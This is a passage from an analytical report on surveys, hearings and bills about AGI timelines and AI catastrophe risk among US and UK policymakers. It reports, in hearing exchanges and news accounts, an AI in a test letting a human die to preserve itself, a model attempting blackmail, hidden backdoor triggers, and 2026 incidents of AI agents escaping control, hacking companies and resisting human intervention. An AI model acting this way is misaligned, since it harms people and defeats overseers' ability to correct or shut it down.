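In an optional section, the institute also asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. Forty-two people answered the section, mostly cybersecurity experts. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent, or about 20 people, said it depended entirely on implementation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss this result early in their report as if it came from the whole sample.

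### Catastrophe and the 61 percent

Asked about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent of respondents chose 10 percent or higher, and 40 percent chose 5 percent or higher. Most gave lower figures, typically from 1 percent to just under 5 percent. A majority put the risk of extinction over the next 50 years below 1 percent.

The practitioners seem less worried than AI experts surveyed by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two surveys defined catastrophe differently. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Their definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100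 billion in losses, or severe intangible harm to civilisation. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore count in that survey but not in the practitioners'.

The best-known result compares each respondent's estimate of catastrophic risk with the highest level they would accept in exchange for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. About 35 percent set their limit below 1 percent. Another 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Nearly a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

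Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Respondents | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both | 55 | – | 50% |

The headline figure of 61 percent represents 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample: 25 whose estimate was above their limit and nine whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. The nine are ambiguous because someone who put the risk at 1 percent and would accept 4 percent could land in the same range for both questions, even though the risk is well within that person's limit.

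The executive summary correctly says that the 61 percent applies to those who answered both questions. The press release gives the figure without saying whom it covers, and the foreword has "a majority of respondents" at or above their limit. Elsewhere in the report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe "actual levels of risk right now already exceed their own personal threshold", and a chart heading in the appendix makes a similar claim. But only 45 percent of the 56 were above their limit, and the question was about the whole period to 2050, not the present. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described the 61 percent as a finding about the risk of losing control. But the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, and respondents ranked hostile use of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, as the top threat.

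Even with the right base, the figure depends on both how much risk respondents see and how much they would accept. A respondent who sees a 2 percent risk and would accept less than 1 percent is above their limit, while a far more pessimistic one who sees a 15 percent risk and would accept 25 percent is below theirs. The result shows that many of the people willing to answer think AI development is too dangerous by their own standards, but not that most of them think a catastrophe is likely.

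Respondents also did not draw a clear policy conclusion from their estimates. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. The foreword describes this as a preference "already tilted toward caution", but only about three more people favoured safety than speed.

The people who did not respond could also change these numbers a great deal. If all 111 respondents were among the 350 people invited and all answered the catastrophe question, about 29 of them (26 percent) gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If the other 239 people were half as likely to hold that view, the share among everyone invited would be 17 percent. Even that figure would not be an estimate for American national security officials in general, because the institute chose whom to invite.

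### What happened after the survey closed

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, six days after the last responses came in. Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. None of the respondents could have read these disclosures. A quick reader could easily miss this, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the incidents right beside the results on loss of control, as cases of dangers that specialists had known only in theory. Tkeshelashvili points out the timing in the press release and suggests treating the findings as a baseline.

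The incidents might have raised the 33 percent median, but someone who had been imagining a permanent takeover could have lowered their estimate after seeing that engineers eventually stopped the agents. Only a second round of the survey, ideally with the same people, would show which effect was larger.

There was also major AI news while the survey was open. Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model on 9 June. Three days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to that model and another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. People who answered in early May and those who answered in July were therefore reacting to different news, and several respondents wrote that their timelines had shortened in recent months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention this problem but don't publish a comparison of early and late answers.

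Respondents were also divided on whether AGI would arrive with reliable warning: 39 percent were confident that it would, 39 percent were sceptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. Many also pointed out that the government has no agreed process for acting on a warning.

### The dissenters and the colleagues they describe

The written comments include views that a median doesn't show. Besides the respondent who dismissed AGI and ASI as constructs for policy, another argued that the military could improve its capabilities "independent of any judgment about likelihood of AGI/ASI". Several accused companies of changing the definitions to attract investment. One thought that people were "vastly overestimating the gains" from current AI and underestimating its risks, a view that doesn't fit on a scale from sceptic to believer. Others called current language models highly unreliable, and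 one thought AI should have no role in national security or intelligence decisions.

It isn't clear how respondents who find AGI meaningless answered the numerical questions. They may have skipped them, given a distant year or repeated a date they had heard. If they skipped them, the median reflects only the views of people who accept the concept. Repeated dates would make agreement look stronger than it is.

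The most common complaint was that the national security community is behind. Respondents described colleagues who assume they have more time than they do, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report near-universal agreement that the sector underestimates the pace of AI progress. The question encouraged such answers because it asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, which implies that there is one. The agreement also wasn't quite universal. One respondent thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. Another complained that leaders "focused too much on the risk". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which puts speed ahead of perfecting alignment, is also hard to reconcile with a leadership that thinks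 it has plenty of time.

Respondents who think the officials around them underestimate the pace of AI are implying that those officials would give later dates. If they are right, 2032 is the best guess of a group that follows AI closely, and the median for the rest of the American national security community would be later, though nobody has measured by how much.

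## Surveys of legislators, their staff and local officials

No published poll of British MPs, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) or congressional staff appears to cover when AGI will arrive or whether AI could cause human extinction. The national security survey is of little help here, because few of its respondents had worked in or for Congress. Pollsters have mostly asked legislators and their staff how they feel about AI, whether they use it and who should regulate it. The answers still give some idea of how settled their views are and what could go wrong with a poll about AGI.

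### British MPs

In May 2023 the polling firm YouGov questioned 108 MPs online for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. So at least 21 percent of the sample, nearly half of the optimists, were optimistic without feeling that they understood these implications. If asked about AGI, many of these MPs would probably answer without having a real opinion.

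Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reported that the other MPs were split between pessimism (27 percent) and uncertainty (29 percent). MPs had firmer opinions about familiar uses. Fifty-seven percent were comfortable with AI filtering spam and fraud out of email, and 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. YouGov also asked about AI deciding which harmful posts to moderate; 38 percent were uncomfortable, 30 percent were comfortable and 32 percent took neither side or didn't know.

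None of the published results concerns AGI, loss of control or extinction, although prominent AI scientists signed a statement about extinction that same month. Appraise's co-founder, James Boyd-Wallis, warned in UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) that too much focus on "long-term fear factors" could distract from AI's present benefits and risks. His view may not be why the questions are missing, but sponsors decide what a poll covers. The Future of Life Institute, for example, supported the national security survey, which asked about an AI catastrophe. The missing questions are therefore poor evidence that MPs had no view on these topics.

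The sample covered about one MP in six, a large share for a poll of politicians. If it were random, the 44 percent would probably be within nine points of the true figure. Comparisons between parties are much less reliable. UKTN called the opposition "even more sceptical" of regulators because 6 percent of Labour MPs had confidence in them, compared with 7 percent of Conservatives. If the sample matched the party balance of the House of Commons, those percentages represent about two Labour MPs and four Conservatives.

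### Congressional staff and federal officials

In 2026 the consultancy Penta Group surveyed a far larger group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. The results in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* cover only how they use AI. Six in ten use it at least daily, including 69 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats. These figures are little evidence of what they believe about AI, because a daily user may regard a chatbot as a better search engine or as an early form of superintelligence. But 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, so chatbots may already influence what some officials think about AI itself.

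Other polls of congressional staff cover their expectations for AI legislation. The pollster LSG questioned 85 senior staffers for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025). A quarter thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026 (38 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill April Edition* (2026), 11 percent thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended. These answers depend on staffers' views of Congress, so they don't show whether staffers fear that AI could cause extinction.

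Polls of more junior aides have covered who should make the rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a series of articles on polls by CNCT Capitol Pulse, reported that 86 percent of aides wanted government rather than private industry to regulate AI. This is roughly the simple average of 77 percent among Republican aides and 96 percent among Democratic aides, so it is right only if roughly equal numbers of each answered. It is also lower than the figure for either age group, which was 88 percent for aides over 30 and 94 percent for younger ones. The overall share should lie between those two unless some respondents fell outside both groups.

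IFS's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported in February that 57 percent of aides polled wanted a mix of federal and state rules. Another 37 percent wanted only federal rules, according to HillFaith, which gives no sample size for either poll.

It is unclear whose opinion even a well-run staff poll measures. LSG sometimes asks staffers for their own views and sometimes for their boss's. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) includes an April 2025 question on whether "the member of Congress you work for" supported new tariffs on countries across the world. Forty-two percent of Republican staffers said their member opposed them, a position that was awkward for a Republican to take in public.

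An anonymous aide may therefore reveal views that a legislator would hide, and surveys could use the same approach to ask about legislators' views on extinction from AI. It would work badly if the aide and the legislator had never discussed the subject. Most aides have probably heard their boss talk about tariffs, but an aide who had never heard them mention superintelligence would have to guess, perhaps from the legislator's party or the aide's own opinion.

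Anonymity is also harder to guarantee in a small group. According to its tables, the November 2025 poll apparently had only one respondent over 56, who worked for a Republican in the Senate. Colleagues might be able to guess who it was, but they couldn't look up that person's answers because the tables break down opinions only by party and chamber. Even so, a staffer whose view of extinction would embarrass their boss might skip the question.

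### State legislators and local officials

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, came closer to asking about beliefs on risk. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 US state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey, a response rate of about 2 percent. Respondents chose between saying that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks are not too hard to address, and saying that those risks are "a major concern" that innovators need to take more seriously. Seventy-three percent chose the second statement (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans).

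"Social and ethical risks" could mean anything from biased hiring software to human extinction, so the answers do not show which risks the legislators had in mind. When asked an even broader question, 96 percent said they supported careful management of AI. The legislators gave these answers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. Pollsters can correct this by weighting, which means counting each Democrat's answer as slightly more than one and each Republican's as slightly less. Weighting by party would barely change the 73 percent figure because the parties nearly agreed. It would matter more for the question on regulation, where 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight. Excluding independents, support for formal regulation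 was about 48 percent in the sample and would be about 51 percent after weighting.

If legislators in both parties are more likely to reply when they are already interested in AI, weighting by party can't correct for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 percent of the 7,355 legislators were very worried about AI and that one in ten of those replied, giving 74 replies. If the other 55 replies came from the remaining 6,620 legislators, 57 percent of the sample would be very worried, compared with 10 percent of all legislators. A distortion this large is possible with a response rate of 2 percent.

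Respondents also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI, which may indicate whose warnings legislators would believe. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, though, academics ranked second on average in both parties. A professor's forecast might therefore persuade some legislators whom a company's would not, although the survey included no questions about forecasts.

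Two of the same researchers, Schiff and Schiff, had earlier studied legislators without a questionnaire. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and others described the think tank. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reported that stories held legislators' interest as well as expert information did. Emails about ethical harm were also as engaging as those about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

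This experiment covered almost every office, so it was not limited to volunteers. However, it measured attention rather than belief. A legislator may open an email about a danger because they fear it or because they find the idea absurd, and in many offices a staff member will have opened it first.

Local officials have answered in larger numbers. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They note that few studies have examined political elites' views on AI. Their main results cover the effects officials expected and the rules they wanted, but not when they expected AGI or how likely they thought extinction was. Democrats supported regulation more strongly in both years, but Republicans moved towards majority support between 2022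 and 2023. Answers made up at random would tend to cancel out, so this shift suggests that something influenced the group, but it doesn't show whether the officials had formed lasting beliefs or were reacting to a few months of headlines.

Research on MEPs has relied on the public record. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) studied their attitudes using transcripts of hearings by the European Parliament's special committee on AI, and focused on bias and discrimination.

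The table lists the published question in each survey that comes closest to AGI or catastrophe.

| Source | Respondents | Date | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraise | 108 British MPs | May 2023 | Whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI |
| Axios | 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff | 2026 | None, as all the results are about use |
| Punchbowl News | 85 senior congressional staffers | November 2025 | Whether Congress will override state AI rules |
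| HillFaith | Congressional aides, number not given | Reported February 2026 | Which level of government should regulate AI |
| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 US state legislative offices | Late 2021 to early 2022 | Whether social and ethical risks are a major concern |
| Hatz and colleagues | 524 and 504 local US officials | 2022 and 2023 | What effects AI will have on their communities and the country |

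### Comparing policymakers with researchers and the public

These polls have no numbers on catastrophe, so only the national security survey can be compared with surveys of AI researchers. In that survey, by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050. Half of the AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts gave a probability of 5 percent or more to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

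The two groups were judging different events, so their answers don't show that the researchers were more worried. A pandemic that killed 50 million people and left governments standing would count only under the practitioners' question, while permanent AI rule over a living human population would count only under the researchers' question. The researchers' question, as the magazine describes it, also had no deadline, so someone who expected no danger before 2100 could still have answered 5 percent.

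The wording can also affect who answers. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined after reading the questions, which he thought were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate researchers' concern. Sceptical legislators might likewise decline to answer a poll about extinction.

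RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* was worded differently from the AI Impacts survey, and only 3 percent of its respondents said that out-of-control AI threatening human existence worried them most. The two results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

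Two questions in the same survey can give opposite impressions of what respondents believe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A poll of MPs that included only one of the statements could make them look either alarmed or dismissive, depending on which one it used.

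Timelines are just as hard to compare. The practitioners' median date for AGI was 2032, whereas the researchers' median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, found that changing how the question is framed can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which could account for the whole gap. The researchers also answered in 2023, nearly three years before the practitioners, and their median was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after machines that outperform humans at every task.

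Public polls rarely ask for probabilities. In mid-August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war. Someone who put the total risk of extinction at one in a million could still answer this question, so the responses don't show that people thought extinction was likely.

Questions about people's general mood towards AI are closer to the one MPs answered. In another poll that month, YouGov (2025) found that 32 percent of American adults expected AI to affect society positively, fewer than the 44 percent of MPs who had felt optimistic in 2023. But the two polls were in different countries and more than two years apart, and the Americans could also answer "neither positive nor negative", as 16 percent did. In spring 2026, when YouGov (2026) let Americans choose as many feelings about AI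 as they liked, 54 percent said they were cautious and 47 percent concerned, but an optimistic MP could also have chosen both if asked the same question.

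## What members of the US Congress say in hearings, speeches and bills

Some members of Congress have spoken about AGI and extinction under their own names, unlike respondents to anonymous surveys. Much of this record comes from hearings, where what a member says is partly shaped by other people. The majority party on a committee chooses the topic and most of the witnesses, and the minority usually picks one. Each member then has about five minutes, spends most of it asking questions, and often reads from a draft by staff.

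On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Beall warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, and Clark thought "powerful AI" could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Members would probably have said little about loss of control or timelines if the witnesses had been chip exporters.

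Even official transcripts can misattribute statements. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked a witness, Beall, about data centres abroad, and part of Beall's answer appears under Johnson's name. Anyone who collected statements by speaker name would attribute Beall's opinion to Johnson.

### Adopting a claim and asking about it

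Before any witness had spoken, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement, in which the last humans fight a rogue army of machines. He called the army a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe," and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act.

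Near the end of the hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised a similar danger but attributed it to Beall's testimony, which she said "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AGI or ASI. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers.

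Tokuda's words are some evidence that she believed the claim, though weaker evidence than Krishnamoorthi's, because strictly she only put the claim to a witness and asked what followed from it. People rarely say that testimony "makes clear" something they think is false, and she took some concern for granted when she asked whether they should "also" be concerned about authoritarian states losing control. She or her staff had probably prepared the question from Beall's written testimony, since he had not used the word "existential" aloud. Neither member gave a date or a probability.

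At the same hearing, Krishnamoorthi made an assertion in the form of a question when he asked Clark to confirm that an AI in an Anthropic experiment had let a human die to save itself. Clark replied that this happened only in extreme test scenarios, and Krishnamoorthi concluded, "So the answer is yes". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark told him not to be, because companies study such behaviour and publish the results. After a further answer about AI systems with hidden triggers, Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". He could not have drafted that reply in advance, so it is better evidence of unease than his question was, although it concerned deceptive software and not extinction.

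Clark repeated his timeline several times, and no member disputed or adopted it. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, used it to argue against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The other members may have agreed with Clark, or they may have had no view and preferred to spend their five minutes on other topics.

### From 2007 to the summer of 2026

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, discussed this subject long before most of his colleagues. In his speech *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) called creating intelligence beyond a human being's "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He also reported a consensus among experts at a House committee that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. That would be about 2032 if counted from the speech, though he updated the text in 2013.

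In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Sherman (2023), in *Issues of the Day*, told the House that engineered intelligence "will not affect us until the second half of this century". This was at least 18 years later than the date he had given before, even though AI was advancing quickly. His concern has changed much less than his timeline. The earlier date was the experts' estimate rather than his own, and in 2023 he may have been thinking of effects that would come well after a machine first outperformed people.

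Rep. Brad Sherman has since written a bill about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives (Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*). He also held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing and recommended it, which Soares had found members unwilling to do in public. In a graduation speech at the University of California, Los Angeles, in June 2026, he returned to the warning he had given there 21 years earlier (Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). Few members have raised the subject unprompted for so long, which by Converse's test suggests a settled view.

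Most senators came to the subject later. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and to propose rules on that basis. Kennedy's question isn't evidence that he believed this, since he only asked the witnesses to assume it.

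That December, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a forum on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". His choice of topic showed that he thought it deserved senators' time. But the forum was closed, so the public cannot compare senators' questions there with those they had asked Altman.

Floor speeches are easier to interpret than hearings because members are not questioning a witness. On 25 February 2026 Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate that "some very knowledgeable people fear" superintelligence could escape human control. Later in the same speech, which is in the Congressional Record, he stated the fear as his own, saying he was "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI". He openly relied on experts such as the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and said he had failed physics in college. Most of the speech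 was about jobs, billionaires and children, and he proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which people could also support solely out of concern about electricity bills.

Members' worries around the April 2026 House roundtable ranged more widely than the headline about "fears of 'destruction'" suggests. Of the eight members in the article, which the Office of Rep. Dave Min republished, only Eli Crane raised the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on their constituents. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared AI in a factory to *Star Trek*. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that AI might block American forces from killing because a model had judged it immoral, which would be a form of loss of control.

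In response to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu, who had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue" and "even resist human intervention" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). Moran said that "stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Both statements concern loss of control and do not mention extinction.

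Members' statements are also not fully independent of one another. Beall testified in June 2025, spoke at the April 2026 roundtable, and then endorsed the Kill Switch Act in a release by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If several members learned about loss of control from the same advocate, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the view alone.

### Bills as statements by their sponsors

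Sponsoring a bill is more deliberate than asking a question at a hearing, since sponsors choose to put their names to a text. But members introduce thousands of bills in each Congress and most never get a vote, so a bill's sponsors rarely have to deal with its effects.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | AGI would have to be aligned with human values and obey laws that apply to people | Announced June 2025, apparently never introduced |
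| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Developers would have to submit the largest models to federal testing | Introduced September 2025, no committee action by June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | The government could order companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models | Introduced July 2026, not enacted |
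| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Superintelligence would be illegal, and advanced development would pause until safety rules exist | Unveiled September 2026, not enacted |

Josh Hawley of Missouri and Blumenthal wrote the most detailed text. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" but doesn't give a date for reaching them.

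They commit themselves to even less on extinction. The programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity". That wording, like Baroness Lloyd's answer to Parliament, is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. The department would also have to draw up options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Blumenthal had treated extinction as a matter of jobs in 2023, so his support for this wording suggests he had come to take it more seriously, or at least was willing to be seen doing so. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The bill was still in the Commerce Committee that June, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

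Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further. Their bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is closer to the usual definition of AGI, so the ban would probably cover AGI too. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both described a ban on systems that exceed human ability.

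Hawley and Blumenthal wrote "match or exceed" too, but under their bill a superintelligent system must also be able to work autonomously for long stretches and modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. A system that equalled people at most tasks but could not modify itself might be illegal under the first bill without counting as superintelligence under the second.

Sanders and Casar announced their plan in response to recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and hacked other companies, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement came on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post about AI killing everyone, so they were not reacting to the post. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, Sanders told reporters that he feared a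 catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Either would fall far short of extinction. He also had an election in mind, saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). But he had voiced the same fear in the Senate seven months earlier, so the campaign cannot be his only reason for raising it.

In November 2026 Democrats won the House and the Senate, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, planned to propose independent testing of leading models, and that Casar wanted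 AI executives to testify under oath. Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate again, named the effect of data centres on energy costs among his priorities, perhaps only because more voters complain about energy bills than about superintelligence.

It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected Congress to pass strong rules for advanced AI within months. But Donald Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. As long as members expect a veto, sponsoring a ban will remain a fairly low-risk way to show concern.

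### Party differences and members without fear

Members of both parties have voiced concern about losing control of AI, but they differ more clearly on what to do about it. The proposal for an outright ban came from two progressives, while the Republicans Hawley, Blackburn and Moran backed testing or a shutdown power. These members chose to act, so their positions don't show how common such concern is in either party.

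Competition with China is a more common theme. Fourteen members spoke at the June 2025 hearing, and all except André Carson and Ro Khanna mentioned China or a race that America had to win. Only four members, the Democrats Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Ritchie Torres and the Republican Dunn, mentioned AGI or superintelligence by name. The committee was set up to study China, so the same members might have divided their time differently elsewhere. At the hearing, Khanna asked about mandatory safety checks and jobs. Roll Call reported that by September 2026 he was the committee's senior Democrat and was calling for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

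Torres, who represents part of New York City, compared the race for superintelligence to the Manhattan Project and said that the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the 21st century. He voiced no fear of the technology itself, though he had only five minutes and may have had fears he didn't mention. He went on to defend tax credits for clean energy because AI needs electricity. He apparently thinks superintelligence is achievable, perhaps soon.

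Moran's views are less clear. At the hearing he said that America could win if government would "just get out of the way", but he also asked about AI that conducts its own research and solves problems in ways "that we can't control". Beall told him that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors. Moran "absolutely" agreed, though he had asked for a red line that the Chinese must not cross. Thirteen months later he proposed letting the US government shut down American models. The hack may have changed his mind, or he may have held both views from the start.

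Johnson accepted that safety mattered but called safety and speed "conflicting values", and asked whether too much safety would make America lose the race. The risk of losing is a reason to limit precautions even for someone who thinks the danger is real.

Open dismissal of extinction risk by a named member is rarer in this record. No member dismissed it at the June 2025 hearing, and at the roundtable it was a panellist who did. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, came close in March 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he often had to explain to colleagues that the chief dangers would not come from evil robots with lasers in their eyes. He was more worried about surveillance and the misuse of personal data. He was arguing about which dangers deserve attention, and he rejected a film cliché more clearly than he rejected loss of control. Obernolte and Trahan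 have since sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI.

### When the existential threat is China

A member who sincerely calls something "existential" may not mean that it could cause human extinction. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who first chaired the China committee, opened its first hearing in February 2023 by calling the contest with the Chinese Communist Party "an existential struggle". He was talking about American freedom, and AI was not the source of the threat. If a colleague used the same phrase about the AI race, a researcher could easily miscount it as fear of extinction.

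An American victory in the AI race would remove the danger Gallagher describes, but not the dangers Sanders and Tokuda describe. Sanders told the Senate that nobody should win a race "to build an AI that destroys the planet", and Tokuda asked about a loss of control by any country, "including our own".

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter written that week, quoted Johnson's best-known remark, that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members and that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. The quotation ends there, but in the transcript Johnson goes on to tell Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis", and concludes, "We have got to win." Beall had in fact warned of a crisis if *any* nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one, not only if the United States lost the race.

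Krishnamoorthi is harder to interpret. Right after the *Matrix* clip, he said that China was pushing to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". "Which" could refer to China or to AGI. He must have meant AGI, because he demanded that American AI also be proved safe before release, and beating China would not satisfy that demand.

The test can still fail when a member thinks winning the race is the way to stay safe. Clark argued at the hearing that America had to win the race, but that winning would not be enough without safety. A member who agreed with him but had time to make only the first point would sound the same as one who worried only about China.

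## Counting and classifying AGI and extinction language in legislative records

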